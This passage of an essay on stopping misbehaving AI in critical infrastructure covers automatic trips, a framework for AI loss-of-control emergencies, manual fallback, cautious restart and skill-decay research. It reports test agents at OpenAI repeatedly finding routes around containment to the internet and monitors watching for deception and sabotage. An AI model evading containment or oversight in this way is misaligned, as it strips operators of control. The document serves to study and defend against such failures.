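Industries where minutes matter have relied on automatic trips for decades. Many chemical plants have a safety system with its own sensors and controller, so it can shut equipment down when the pressure or temperature gets too high, even if the ordinary controls have failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives three more examples: the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors, automatic disconnection on power grids when the frequency is abnormal, and trading halts when share prices plunge.

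Knight Capital is good evidence for this view. The account in which the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight's purchases and sales had left it with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If these grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic trip at that point would have stopped the orders before anyone had looked at a screen. Knight already had such trips for some of one trading group's strategies.

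AI agents strengthen the case for automatic shutdown because they can do a lot in the time it takes a person to read an alert. OpenAI has concluded that safeguards need to operate as fast as the agents do. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company wrote to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing automated shutdown. Casar (2026) dates the letter to 31 August, while press reports give 2 September. OpenAI's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown, which it would use only for severe misalignment, with milder responses to lesser cases. As a step towards this, it is building a system that alerts staff and ends a test if they do not respond within a short time.

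For now, people decide whether to stop an AI system, and they may be slow to do so. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the 30 minutes in the title are for checking whether an alert is real, and that OpenAI has given no figure for the total time between an alert and the agent being stopped. If notification and checking each took the full 30 minutes, an hour would pass before anyone began to pause the agent.

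A working automatic trip would make the night shift's skill much less important. Specialists could design the trip and test it regularly, and every shift would benefit. This argument is strong when a failure is fast and easy to measure and a stop does little harm. Knight's staff needed a trip far more than extra practice at disconnecting the program by hand.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic stops suit only some emergencies. The framework covers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only through extreme sacrifice. It divides these into accidental and adversarial cases.

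In an accidental case, the danger comes from how systems interact. For instance, many AI agents might respond to one another too fast for people to follow and use up money or electricity that others need. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases. These are automatic stops that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. They work because separating the systems ends the dangerous interaction.

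In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever people do. Gruetzemacher recommends that officials respond by authorizing increasingly severe measures, from isolating one system, through disrupting networks, to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the AI could do no more harm, because a hidden copy could start up again if they lifted a measure too early.

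Gruetzemacher generally rules out circuit breakers for the most severe measures, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for huge numbers of people. The exception is when people have already lost the ability to respond, in which case an automatic stop with an extreme threshold might be useful.

The pump AI is clearly a case for a circuit breaker. But staff may not know at first which kind of emergency they have, and the framework deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify one. Detecting and verifying the emergency took most of the time at Knight and at the invented utility.

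The OpenAI incident had features of both kinds. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that escaping human control was a goal in itself, but they kept finding ways around the barriers. After they caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another route to the internet. Resuming so quickly would have been reasonable after an ordinary outage, but it was a mistake with agents that would keep looking for a way through. The mistake illustrates Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment before the threat has gone.

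### What a trip cannot do

An automatic trip needs something to measure, such as the water level in a tank or the frequency of a grid. No gauge shows that an alarm agent has misjudged which alarms matter. OpenAI's monitors check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as deception and sabotage, but this is closer to judgement than to measurement. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI used what it learned from that incident to improve its detection of this type of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

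An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring the AI's effects instead. The utility doesn't need to detect the alarm agent's mistake if an independent gauge can show that the tanks are emptying. This works less well when an AI gives people plausible but bad advice, because the effects may take weeks to appear and may look like somebody else's error.

Serious harm can also build up while every measurement stays within its limit. Knight had a control that kept the price of an order within 9.5 percent of the best market price. It could not catch faulty orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 customer orders that set off the trouble, because they arrived before the market opened. If the utility's trip were set to operate when the tanks fell to 40 percent full, the pump AI might keep them at 45 percent every night. The trip would never operate, but the city would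 have little water in reserve for a burst main or a large fire. Somebody who knows how full the tanks should be at midnight might notice this.

Gruetzemacher's own list of accidental losses of control includes an even slower example, in which organizations come to depend on AI over several years while their staff lose the ability to work without it. It is hard to say what measurement should trip a circuit breaker in that case, or how tripping it would help, since by then the staff could not run the service themselves.

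Tighter limits catch more failures but also cause more false stops, and people who tire of false stops tend to switch the protection off. Something similar happened on Piper Alpha, where the fire pumps could start automatically but the staff put them on manual whenever divers were in the water, for fear that a pump would suck a diver into its intake. According to Macleod and Richardson, diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. After the explosion, smoke and fire prevented anyone from reaching them. The pumps might not have helped much anyway, as the explosion may have damaged the system and many sprinkler heads were blocked. The staff's decision is understandable, because a diver had survived being sucked into a pipe a few years earlier, and a fire that needed all the pumps must have seemed very unlikely.

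Gruetzemacher also proposes that a circuit breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the AI if the breaker itself breaks. This is sensible, since a broken breaker could otherwise leave a dangerous system running. But a faulty sensor or a loose cable can then also disconnect the AI without warning, so this default is safe only if the staff can run the service without the AI.

Suppose the utility installs a trip, an independent gauge that disconnects the pump AI when a tank falls to half full. A simple controller then runs the pumps to refill the tank. On the night of the bad schedule, the tank reaches that level at 2 am. Confirming still takes 15 minutes, so the time to stop is 75 minutes instead of 208, leaving 225 minutes instead of 92.

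They also have to work out why the trip operated. The AI may have let the tank run down, the gauge may be faulty, or a main may have burst. If a main has burst, the simple controller is now pumping water into the street. They have to decide whether to leave that controller running or control the pumps themselves, and later whether it is safe to reconnect the AI. If the trip operates only once every few years, the two people on duty may never have done any of this.

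## Running the service without the AI, and switching it back on

People may leave a misbehaving AI on because they fear what will happen without it. The one-in-a-thousand threshold for stopping the water utility's AI was based on a needless stop costing $2,000, which assumed that the night shift could run the pumps well by themselves.

Suppose instead that they have never done it, and there is a one-in-five chance that their attempt leaves the city dry, at a cost of $2 million. The expected cost of stopping is then

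*$2,000 + 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $402,000*

and stopping is worthwhile only if it averts a disaster that is more than about 20 percent likely. The threshold is 200 times higher, although the switch and the staff's authority to use it are exactly as before. Nobody on a night shift does this sum, but a worker who doubts that the team can cope will reach much the same conclusion.

The staff may also lose the AI without choosing to. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that such a switch could disrupt daily work around the world and that organizations need to plan for it. A customer needs the same fallback whether the customer or the provider stops the AI.

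### What goes and what stays

An AI system in a plant often chooses setpoints, the target values (such as a tank level or a temperature) that ordinary control equipment then maintains. When the AI stops, a person or another system has to choose them. The table shows what would change at the invented water utility, assuming it also has an AI tool for planning repairs.

| Job | With the AI on | With the AI off |
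|---|---|---|
| Choosing pumps and tank levels | A new schedule every 15 minutes | A simple controller keeps the tanks near a fixed level, or staff choose |
| Predicting demand | A forecast from weather and past use | Yesterday's figures and the staff's own judgement |
| Handling alarms | A short list, sorted by importance | Every alarm, in the order it arrives |
| Planning repairs | Predicted failures and written work instructions | The maintenance log and the manufacturer's manual |
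| Checking the tanks | A summary on one screen | Gauges and the ordinary control screens |
| Protecting equipment | Independent safety devices | The same devices |

Most of the equipment is still there. If a pump overheats, its safety device will still stop it, and the emergency buttons, drawings and paper procedures don't depend on the AI. The staff mainly lose up-to-date knowledge of how to run the equipment. The last pump schedule that a person drew up is three years old, and if the city has added a suburb since then, the schedule is wrong. The paper procedures may be just as old, and in newer ones the first step may be to open the AI's screen.

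The fallback can be a simple automatic control instead of a person. A float switch that starts a pump when the tank is low will waste some money, because it runs the pump whatever the price of electricity, but it doesn't depend on staff staying in practice. A float switch monitored by staff is probably the best first fallback for the water utility. Some sites don't have a simple automatic option. At Yokkaichi, staff would have to adjust the two valves by hand.

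### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partner agencies have given the most direct official advice on this problem, in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology. They warn that staff may lose manual skills, miss safety information because the AI missed it, misread the AI's outputs, or not know how to troubleshoot it.

The main proposed remedy is to give every process that uses AI a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. Companies should set thresholds for triggering the failsafe, such as a minimum level of AI performance or safety. Their contracts with equipment vendors should specify when AI features can be turned off and leave that control with the company. Companies should also ask whether a product can work on site without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud.

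The advice on people is less detailed. CISA recommends writing clear procedures and training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. That would have helped the night shift, who needed to read a tank gauge. The agencies also think that involving people in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies. This is plausible for someone who works out an answer and compares it with the AI's, but less so for someone who approves 50 recommendations in a row.

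The agencies want companies to validate AI models continuously, but they don't say how often a night worker should practice running the plant by hand, or how to check that the worker still can. All of the guidance is voluntary. A company could follow it by installing a changeover switch and writing a procedure, without ever finding out whether the night shift can use them.

### Three months cut off from the outside

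Governments have set a more demanding target for a different reason. They fear that foreign hackers would sabotage power and water in a war. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, launched CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure). It encourages companies to be able to isolate their vital operational technology from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely. The agency warns that isolation will break business processes, and that staff will most likely have to do by hand any automated job that passes data between the isolated systems and other networks. It accepts that some companies will struggle at first, partly because of staffing.

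CISA adopted the idea in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA told American companies to plan to operate in isolation "for weeks to months", and to assume that phone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that intruders already have some access. It also advised them to practise switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. The American Hospital Association (2026) relayed this advice to hospitals. CISA has begun pilot assessments of whether companies can operate this way, but its regional offices, which have a key role in the assessments, have lost many staff.

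More detailed advice followed in July, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists agencies from New Zealand, Britain and the United States among the partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) includes a graduated plan for an imaginary electricity transmission company:

1. Block remote workers from the operational technology.
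2. Block remote access from within the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the operational technology and other systems, such as the office network.
4. Cut the less important connections to other companies' operational technology.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. It keeps a paper copy of the plan and periodically tests isolating all its vital systems, because testing only some may miss an obscure dependency. For example, a control system may rely on the office network to check passwords or set its clocks. After cutting the connections, staff have to keep checking that nobody has restored one by accident.

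This programme is about hackers, but it would also test whether a company can manage without a cloud-hosted AI, which would probably lose contact with the plant by the third step. A water company that could run isolated for three months could also run that long without its cloud-hosted pump AI.

An AI on a computer inside the isolated zone would keep working during the isolation test, so the company could pass while depending on it completely. To find out whether staff can manage without the AI, somebody has to turn it off as well. The July advice also doesn't specify the interval, since "periodically" could mean every month or every decade.

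### A 72-hour test

One proposed test of fallback is whether an organization could run for 72 hours without its AI, in difficult conditions, starting this week. The immediate start rules out a fallback that depends on training planned for next year. Difficult conditions might mean a heatwave, or a night when two people are off sick. The 72 hours span six consecutive 12-hour shifts, so an organization can't rely on a single engineer who remembers how to work without the AI.

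The test distinguishes a real fallback from an assumed one. A fallback is real if the organization has written down what should trigger the switch to manual, the people on duty know who may order it, and they have rehearsed it while managers watched. In an assumed fallback, a document says that staff will switch to manual, but nobody has tried it. An auditor who only reads documents could easily confuse the two.

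During the test, a company can record how long staff take to establish manual control. It can set a target, such as holding the process steady within its safe limits 30 minutes after the AI goes off, and see who meets it. It can also count the mistakes staff make without the AI, and record the share of staff who have ever taken part in a test, which is easy to collect and may be the most embarrassing of the three figures.

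An invented example of a chemical plant shows what such a trial might turn up. An AI has run a distillation column and sorted its alarms for three years. It begins to push the column too hard, the readings swing, and staff turn the AI off. They expect to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes. It takes much longer, because newer staff don't know the normal settings and the AI had also been keeping the neighbouring units in step. One junior worker has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides. These details suggest what to look for in a trial, but because they are invented, they are not evidence of how long a takeover takes.

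If the staff at that plant fail, the independent safety system can still shut the column down. The company loses production, but probably nobody gets hurt. The water utility has no such fallback, so it should be better prepared than the chemical plant, though it probably has fewer people to practise with.

Nobody has shown that 72 hours is the right figure. It is far shorter than Australia's three months, and organizations have had to work by hand for much longer than three days.

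### Three real returns to manual work

None of these cases involved AI. In each, attackers took away computer systems that people had come to rely on.

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, staff at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their control screens moving by themselves and opening breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Hackers were doing the same at two other companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reports more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers without power. To hinder the response, the hackers also disabled the devices that let the control rooms operate breakers remotely, flooded one company's call centre with calls, and scheduled backup power supplies to shut off, which disrupted the phone systems.

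The staff took the control systems offline, sent engineers to work the substations by hand, and restored power within six hours. More than two months later, they were still operating the substations manually because they could not control the breakers remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, describes the response as impressive. It also describes the power companies as operating under constraints after the power came back.

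Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to do something similar in March 2019. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, spread through its computers. The company refused to pay and cut its plants off from its network. Its smelters kept going with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half its normal output in the first days. Staff worked from paper orders, office workers helped on the factory floor, and some retired employees came back to show colleagues how to run things the old way. Recovery took weeks, and the attack cost the company about $70 million.

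A ransomware attack in October 2020 left the main hospital in the University of Vermont's network without electronic patient records for nearly four weeks. Staff wrote orders and notes on paper, and because the phones were down too, they bought walkie-talkies. At one point the cancer centre could treat only about a quarter of its usual chemotherapy patients. Many younger doctors had trained entirely on electronic records and had to learn to write orders on paper during the emergency. The hospital's president later told Congress that the attack had been much harder than the pandemic.

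| Case | How long people worked without the systems | Who did the work | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Over two months, after a six-hour blackout | Engineers sent to substations | About 225,000 customers lost power |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Weeks | Factory and office staff, some retired workers | Lost output, about $70 million |
| Vermont, 2020 | Nearly four weeks | Clinicians, some new to paper | Delayed treatment, including chemotherapy |

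The evidence is mixed on whether these organizations coped because of workers who remembered older methods. Norsk Hydro is the clearest case, since the company would hardly have needed retired workers if its current staff had known everything the retirees did. At the Vermont hospital, staff who remembered paper charts had an obvious advantage, but many others did not remember them and learned to use them. The Ukrainian engineers must have known their substations well enough to work them without the control room, though this may have been part of their ordinary job rather than a skill left over from earlier days.

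There is a good argument that this worry about practice is overdone, because people are adaptable. In all three cases they faced something few of them can have rehearsed in that form, and they kept at least part of the service going with cars, paper and walkie-talkies. An organization that has lost only its AI should find this easier, since its ordinary control systems and phones should work and nobody is attacking it. If people could improvise well enough against hackers who were trying to make recovery difficult, they may also be able to do so when an AI produces a bad pump schedule.

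I think the argument is right about services that can slow down or wait. Norsk Hydro could make fewer parts for a few weeks. The argument fails in the first few hours of something that can't wait. Retired workers won't arrive at 2 am, and a new doctor who takes a week to get used to paper is dangerous in intensive care, though only a nuisance on a quiet ward. Improvising also takes spare people, which a two-person night shift doesn't have. The people who improvised also relied on what someone in the building already knew about breakers, furnaces or drug doses. Twenty years after the AI took over the pumps, there may be nobody working at the utility or retired nearby who ever scheduled them.

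These three cases are also a biased sample, because people write up dramatic recoveries. A small utility that struggled for an afternoon and then turned its system back on would probably not make the news.

SANS and E-ISAC concluded from Ukraine that it was critical for companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating control systems from other networks, rather than rely on improvisation.

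### Finding the cause

Once the service is stable, there will be pressure to switch the AI back on, because it saves money every day and the staff are tired. But the fault that made it misbehave may still be there. OpenAI had this problem when it resumed its hacking tests too soon in July 2026.

In the Ukrainian case, SANS and E-ISAC recommended working out how the event happened and making sure it was contained. That can take a long time. Idaho National Laboratory says the attack was not fully understood until about two months after the blackout, when the US Department of Homeland Security published a formal report.

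People often cannot tell why an AI model produced a particular output, and CISA lists longer recovery times among the consequences. It recommends logging the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can at least see which commands came from the AI.

At the water utility, a log like that would show whether the AI sent the schedule that drained the tanks. If it did, a faulty sensor may have reported that the tanks were full, in which case the model is fine and somebody should replace the sensor. A new sensor wouldn't help if demand has risen since the provider trained the model, making its forecasts too low, if the provider updated the model that week without telling anyone, or if an intruder altered the data.

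Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The utility then has to choose between leaving the AI off and bringing it back under limits strict enough to contain the problem if it happens again, such as a minimum tank level that the pump controller enforces regardless of the AI's commands.

### Advice only, then control

The safest way to switch the AI back on is to have it only advise at first. It receives live data and produces schedules as usual, but has no permission to control the pumps. Staff run the pumps and compare its schedules with their own. The Yokkaichi plant first introduced its AI in much the same way.

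The comparison is only useful if staff write down their own schedule before looking at the AI's, because those who look first will tend to copy it. The trial also has to include conditions like those of the failure. If the AI went wrong on a cold night with heavy demand, good advice on three mild days is little evidence that the repair worked. And because nobody carries out the AI's schedules during the trial, staff can't see how those schedules would have affected the tanks. A simulator can partly show this, for instance by replaying the night of the failure with the repaired system.

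CISA recommends that companies test a new AI system away from live equipment, then on realistic test equipment, and only then in production. It makes sense to treat a returning AI the same way. For the water utility, reasonable conditions for giving it back control of the pumps would be:

- somebody has found and fixed the cause, or has shown that a new limit would have contained the failure;
- the AI handles a replay of the bad night correctly;
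- it has gone an agreed period in advice-only mode without proposing a schedule that staff would have had to reject for safety;
- staff have tested the switch and the independent low-water gauge since the incident;
- a named manager has approved the restart, and it takes place in the daytime with people on duty who can take over again.

The utility should restore the pump AI and the alarm agent separately, because if they came back together, the agent could again hide the first sign of a bad schedule. The utility could also give the pump AI control of one pump before the rest.

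Switching the AI back on can also go wrong. After several days of manual running, the tanks may be at levels the AI has rarely seen, and CISA warns that models become less accurate when the data differ from what they were trained on. Staff should first bring the tanks back to their usual range. They have more work to do if the plant has been isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an isolated plant's software may have missed security updates, and that staff may have brought in malicious code on USB sticks and other removable media while the network was down.

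This could take a week or more, during which staff run the pumps themselves. By the time the AI takes over again, they will be better at the job than they have been for three years.

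## How emergency skills fade without practice

Once the AI takes over again, the staff of the invented water utility stop practising. They may not have to run the pumps by hand again for two years, and by then they will have lost some of the skill. Psychologists call this skill decay and have been measuring it for more than a century.

### Train, wait, retest

Researchers measure skill decay by training people to a set standard, retesting them after weeks or months without practice, and calculating the drop from their last training score.

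Early researchers on skill retention often experimented on themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes one, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. Another tested his own typing after gaps of 25 and 50 years, and was over 80 at the last test. These researchers usually did worse at first than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

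Fast relearning makes decay hard to measure, because every retest is also a practice session. Researchers who average several attempts will understate the loss. In an emergency, only the first attempt may count. If the tanks run dry during a worker's first attempt to run the pumps, it doesn't help that the worker would have succeeded on the third.

### Effect sizes and the 92 percent figure

One study counts errors, another counts seconds, and a third awards points. To combine them in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, researchers convert each result into an effect size:

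*effect size = (average score at retest − average score at end of training) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. An effect size of −1 means that the average score has fallen by one standard deviation. Someone who was in the middle of the group at the end of training now scores lower than about 84 percent of the group did then.

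In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, using 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss within a day of training, and an effect size of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. They explained, as quoted by the economics website Econlib (2016), that people who had gone that long without practice were typically "performing at less than 92% of their performance level" at the end of training.

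After a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 percent of the group had done at the end of training. The average score had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, and on a bell curve about 92 percent of scores lie above a point that far below the average. This figure is a rank, so it doesn't mean that people lose 92 percent of their skill in a year, or 8 percent.

How much skill this represents depends on the spread of the scores. If trainees averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, the average person would fall to 66. With a standard deviation of 20 and the same effect size, that person would fall to 52. The utility needs to know whether that person could still refill the tanks, and neither the effect size nor the rank shows this.

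### What the pooled studies found

Tatel lists the 1998 results by length of the gap in practice and recalculates them for skills that involve movement, such as operating equipment. The recalculation leaves out tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables and uses only research published up to 1998. This table shows both sets of effect sizes, with the number of results behind each in brackets.

| Time without practice | All tasks, 1998 meta-analysis | Movement skills, accuracy only |
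|---|---|---|
| Under a day | 0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| Up to a week | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 results, people seem to have lost more skill after two weeks without practice than after two months. But the studies with different gaps tested different people on different tasks, so the results don't show how one group's skill faded over time. The famous figure for gaps of more than a year also rests on only three results, and Tatel's list has it as −1.27, not −1.4.

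People retained the movement skills much better in the first week, which suggests that the early losses in the 1998 analysis came largely from tasks such as memorizing lists. But after a year without practice, they had lost much of these skills too.

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 results on movement skills from 457 reports. Without practice, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. A worker who last practised a shutdown nine months ago might therefore still do it quickly but make mistakes.

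These monthly rates are averages across very different skills, from surgery to golf. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the gap in practice accounted for only about 14 percent of the differences between studies in accuracy and 5 percent in speed. Of the 493 gaps, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. The research is therefore of little use for predicting what a night worker could do after three years without practice.

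### What speeds up or slows down the loss

Even occasional use seems to help. When people had some chance to use a skill during the gap, their accuracy fell about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly, a large difference given that the average loss is 0.08.

In the 1998 analysis, people also lost more on mainly mental tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). Shutting down an AI system is mainly a mental task, because turning the switch is easy and most of the difficulty is in knowing what to do. Tatel and Ackerman's averages may therefore underestimate how much this skill fades, since they cover only skills with a substantial physical part.

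Studies disagree on whether people lose skill faster on fixed sequences. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis, found more decay on tasks with a set order and a clear end, such as taking a rifle apart, than on tasks that people adjust continuously, such as keeping a sight on a moving target. The 1998 analysis had found the opposite. Tatel found faster loss on fixed sequences when the score combined speed and accuracy, but no difference when it measured accuracy alone.

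People seem to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. One possible reason is that they learn complex tasks more deeply. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) suggest another in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*: complex tests take longer, so people have time to relearn the task during the test. If that is the reason, a task's complexity wouldn't help a worker who has to get the first five minutes right.

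Another common suggestion is overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. A 1992 meta-analysis found that it moderately improved retention. The 1998 analysis found little effect, but 87 percent of its studies didn't report enough to tell how much people had overlearned. The utility would be sensible to have staff repeat the shutdown a few times after they first get it right, since this takes little effort, but it shouldn't count on the extra practice to replace refreshers.

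### An oil-rig emergency on a computer

Few experiments have tested how skills fade in complicated jobs like running a plant. Arthur and colleagues cite nine studies of complex skills since the 1998 analysis. Three are by Kluge and Frank, who have studied how to refresh rarely used procedures in simulated process control, a job much like running a waterworks. According to Arthur and colleagues, these few studies show that the amount and speed of decay are quite different for complex tasks than for simple ones.

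Their own experiment simulated an explosion on an oil rig. They trained 81 students, in teams of three, for five hours over two days. In each ten-minute mission, the students had to shut four oil valves and rescue 20 survivors. Sometimes they worked as a team, with one student directing the rig workers, another the helicopters and another the boats. At other times, each student controlled everything alone. A guide to the task stayed on a second screen throughout.

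The students came back after an average of 73 days. Scores had fallen from 141 points to 86 for students working alone, a loss of 39 percent, and from 279 to 211 for teams, a loss of 24 percent. By their third attempt, both individuals and teams scored higher than they had at the end of training. An hour of practice restored the skill, but the students performed badly in the first ten minutes.

The researchers estimate that teams that went straight into a team mission when retested lost about 93 points, while teams whose members first did a mission alone lost about 35. Working alone had reminded each student how to do every job, including their teammates'. An emergency leaves no time for this warm-up, but the utility could regularly have each night worker practise the whole procedure alone, including the steps a colleague would normally take.

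This experiment is limited because only ten teams started with the team mission, and students with five hours of training are not experienced operators. Skill loss also differed widely between two complicated computer tasks, though both gaps were roughly two months. The students who worked alone on the oil rig had an effect size of about −0.66, while an earlier experiment by Arthur and other colleagues, using a different simulation, found hardly any loss after eight weeks (−0.11 for individuals and −0.12 for teams).

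### What happens to doctors' emergency skills

Emergency doctors have to be ready to perform life-saving procedures they may not have done for months. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of how long these skills last.

Studies disagree widely on how quickly cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) skills fade. Twelve trainee doctors in the Philippines had lost some of the skill within a week. In Nepal, the skills of 43 junior doctors had declined after 30 days. A trial with 38 emergency staff in Oman found no loss at six months, but by a year, skills had declined among those who had not taken a short refresher course at six months. Among 113 emergency doctors in the United States, those who had trained more than two years earlier performed CPR as well as those who had trained recently.

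The American result is weaker evidence of long retention than it looks. The researchers tested each doctor only once, so they didn't measure how anyone's skills changed over time. Emergency doctors also probably get practice in the two years after a course by performing or watching CPR at work. A study of 107 emergency doctors in France and French Guiana may better reflect what happens to workers who never use a skill. The doctors' performance in simulated emergencies involving children had declined six months after training, and by four years they had lost the entire benefit of the course.

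Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, report that skill in managing a patient's airway and using a defibrillator drops four to six months after training, while skill in inserting a dialysis catheter lasts over a year. They found no agreement on how long a health worker can be away before needing a new assessment.

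Experience also affects how long a skill lasts. Main and Anderson describe a comparison in which experienced surgeons kept most of their skill in keyhole surgery 18 months after a course, while novices who took the same course returned to their starting level within 6 to 18 months. At Yokkaichi, the people who adjusted the two valves by hand for years may keep that skill much longer than a recruit who learned it in a two-day course. If so, the plant's skill could appear durable until the older staff retire.

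Oskar and colleagues point out several weaknesses in this research:

- In 81 percent of the studies, researchers were mainly evaluating a training course, and measured retention as part of that.
- Only two studies followed a skill for more than a year.
- Most researchers retested on a fixed date and didn't wait to see when the skill failed. "Retained at three months" may only mean that nobody tested at six.
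- Nearly all the tests used simulators, many had few participants, and about half the studies included only trainees.

The reviewers did not formally grade the quality of the studies either.

In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, Ablordeppey, Terian and colleagues (2025) trained seven emergency doctors in transesophageal echocardiography, which uses an ultrasound probe in the patient's gullet to produce pictures of the heart. The doctors trained on a simulator for four months, until all of them scored 32 out of 32. The COVID-19 pandemic then stopped both training and use for six months. When the researchers retested the doctors without warning or memory aids, the average score was 19, a loss of 41 percent.

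The doctors earned points for naming each of eight views of the heart, describing two adjustments of the probe, and obtaining the picture. They forgot names and adjustments more than they forgot how to get the picture. Their ability to obtain the three views that matter most in a cardiac arrest did not decline. They took 7.3 minutes to obtain all eight views on the first attempt and 4.6 minutes on the second. A month later they scored about 26, still short of full marks.

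The study tested only seven people, and the instructor who trained them also scored them. But it helps explain why the medical literature seems so contradictory. Oskar and colleagues' table includes a 2021 abstract, apparently about the same seven doctors, that reports lasting skill after six months, while the 2025 paper reports a 41 percent loss. Researchers can say that a skill lasted or faded depending on whether they count obtaining the picture or remembering everything about it.

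Asking staff whether they feel competent is an unreliable way to check whether they have kept their skills. In a trial with 16 trainee doctors, self-confidence was a poor guide to their skill at inserting a breathing tube. Gawad, Allen and Fowler (2019), in *Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training*, found only five studies of skill loss among trainee surgeons during research leave, and all five relied on the trainees' or their teachers' beliefs about how much skill the trainees had lost. An employer that asks its night shift whether they feel ready would have the same problem.

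### How often to practise

Suppose the utility tests many workers on its shutdown procedure. Right after training, 95 percent succeed on the first attempt. After six months without practice, 70 percent do. We can use these invented numbers to calculate how often staff should practise.

One common assumption is that skill falls by the same proportion each month, which gives an exponential curve:

*P(t) = P₀ · exp(−t/τ)*

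Here *P(t)* is the chance of success after *t* months, *P₀* is the chance right after training, and *τ* (tau) sets how slowly the skill fades. Putting in the two test results gives

*τ = 6 ÷ ln(0.95 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 19.6 months*

If the utility wants the chance of success to stay above 85 percent, staff have to practise again after

*t = 19.6 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 2.2 months*

If a drill takes 15 minutes, this amounts to less than an hour and a half per worker each year.

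An emergency can happen at any time between drills, so the average chance of success matters as well as the lowest. On this curve, workers who practise once a year have an average chance of about 71 percent, and their chance falls to 52 percent just before the next drill. Practising every six months raises the average to 82 percent, and practising every 2.2 months raises it to 90 percent. These figures assume that each drill brings people back to 95 percent.

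The exponential curve is only one possibility. Tatel fitted straight lines, because curves either did no better or implied that people regained skill by not practising. Main and Anderson cite a review by Britain's General Medical Council that found a steep loss at first and a slower one later. A power curve, *P(t) = P₀ · (1 + t)^(−b)*, has that shape, and *b* ≈ 0.157 fits the same two test results. The three curves give different advice:

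| Shape of the loss | Chance falls to 85% after | Chance after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4 months | 45% |
| Exponential | 2.2 months | 52% |
| Steep at first, then slower (power curve) | 1.0 month | 64% |

All three curves pass through 95 percent at the start and 70 percent at six months, so those two tests cannot show which is right. DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defence study, warns that how a training model represents retention greatly influences its results. The utility could choose between the curves by testing some workers after one month and others after a year. The two groups should not overlap, because the one-month test also gives workers practice.

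Until it has such results, practising every two months would be a reasonable start. Medical trials support refreshers in general, though not that exact interval. Among 112 hospital staff in Australia who learned to use a machine that performs chest compressions, those who had a refresher at four months started the machine faster at six months than those who had none.

### What a checklist can carry

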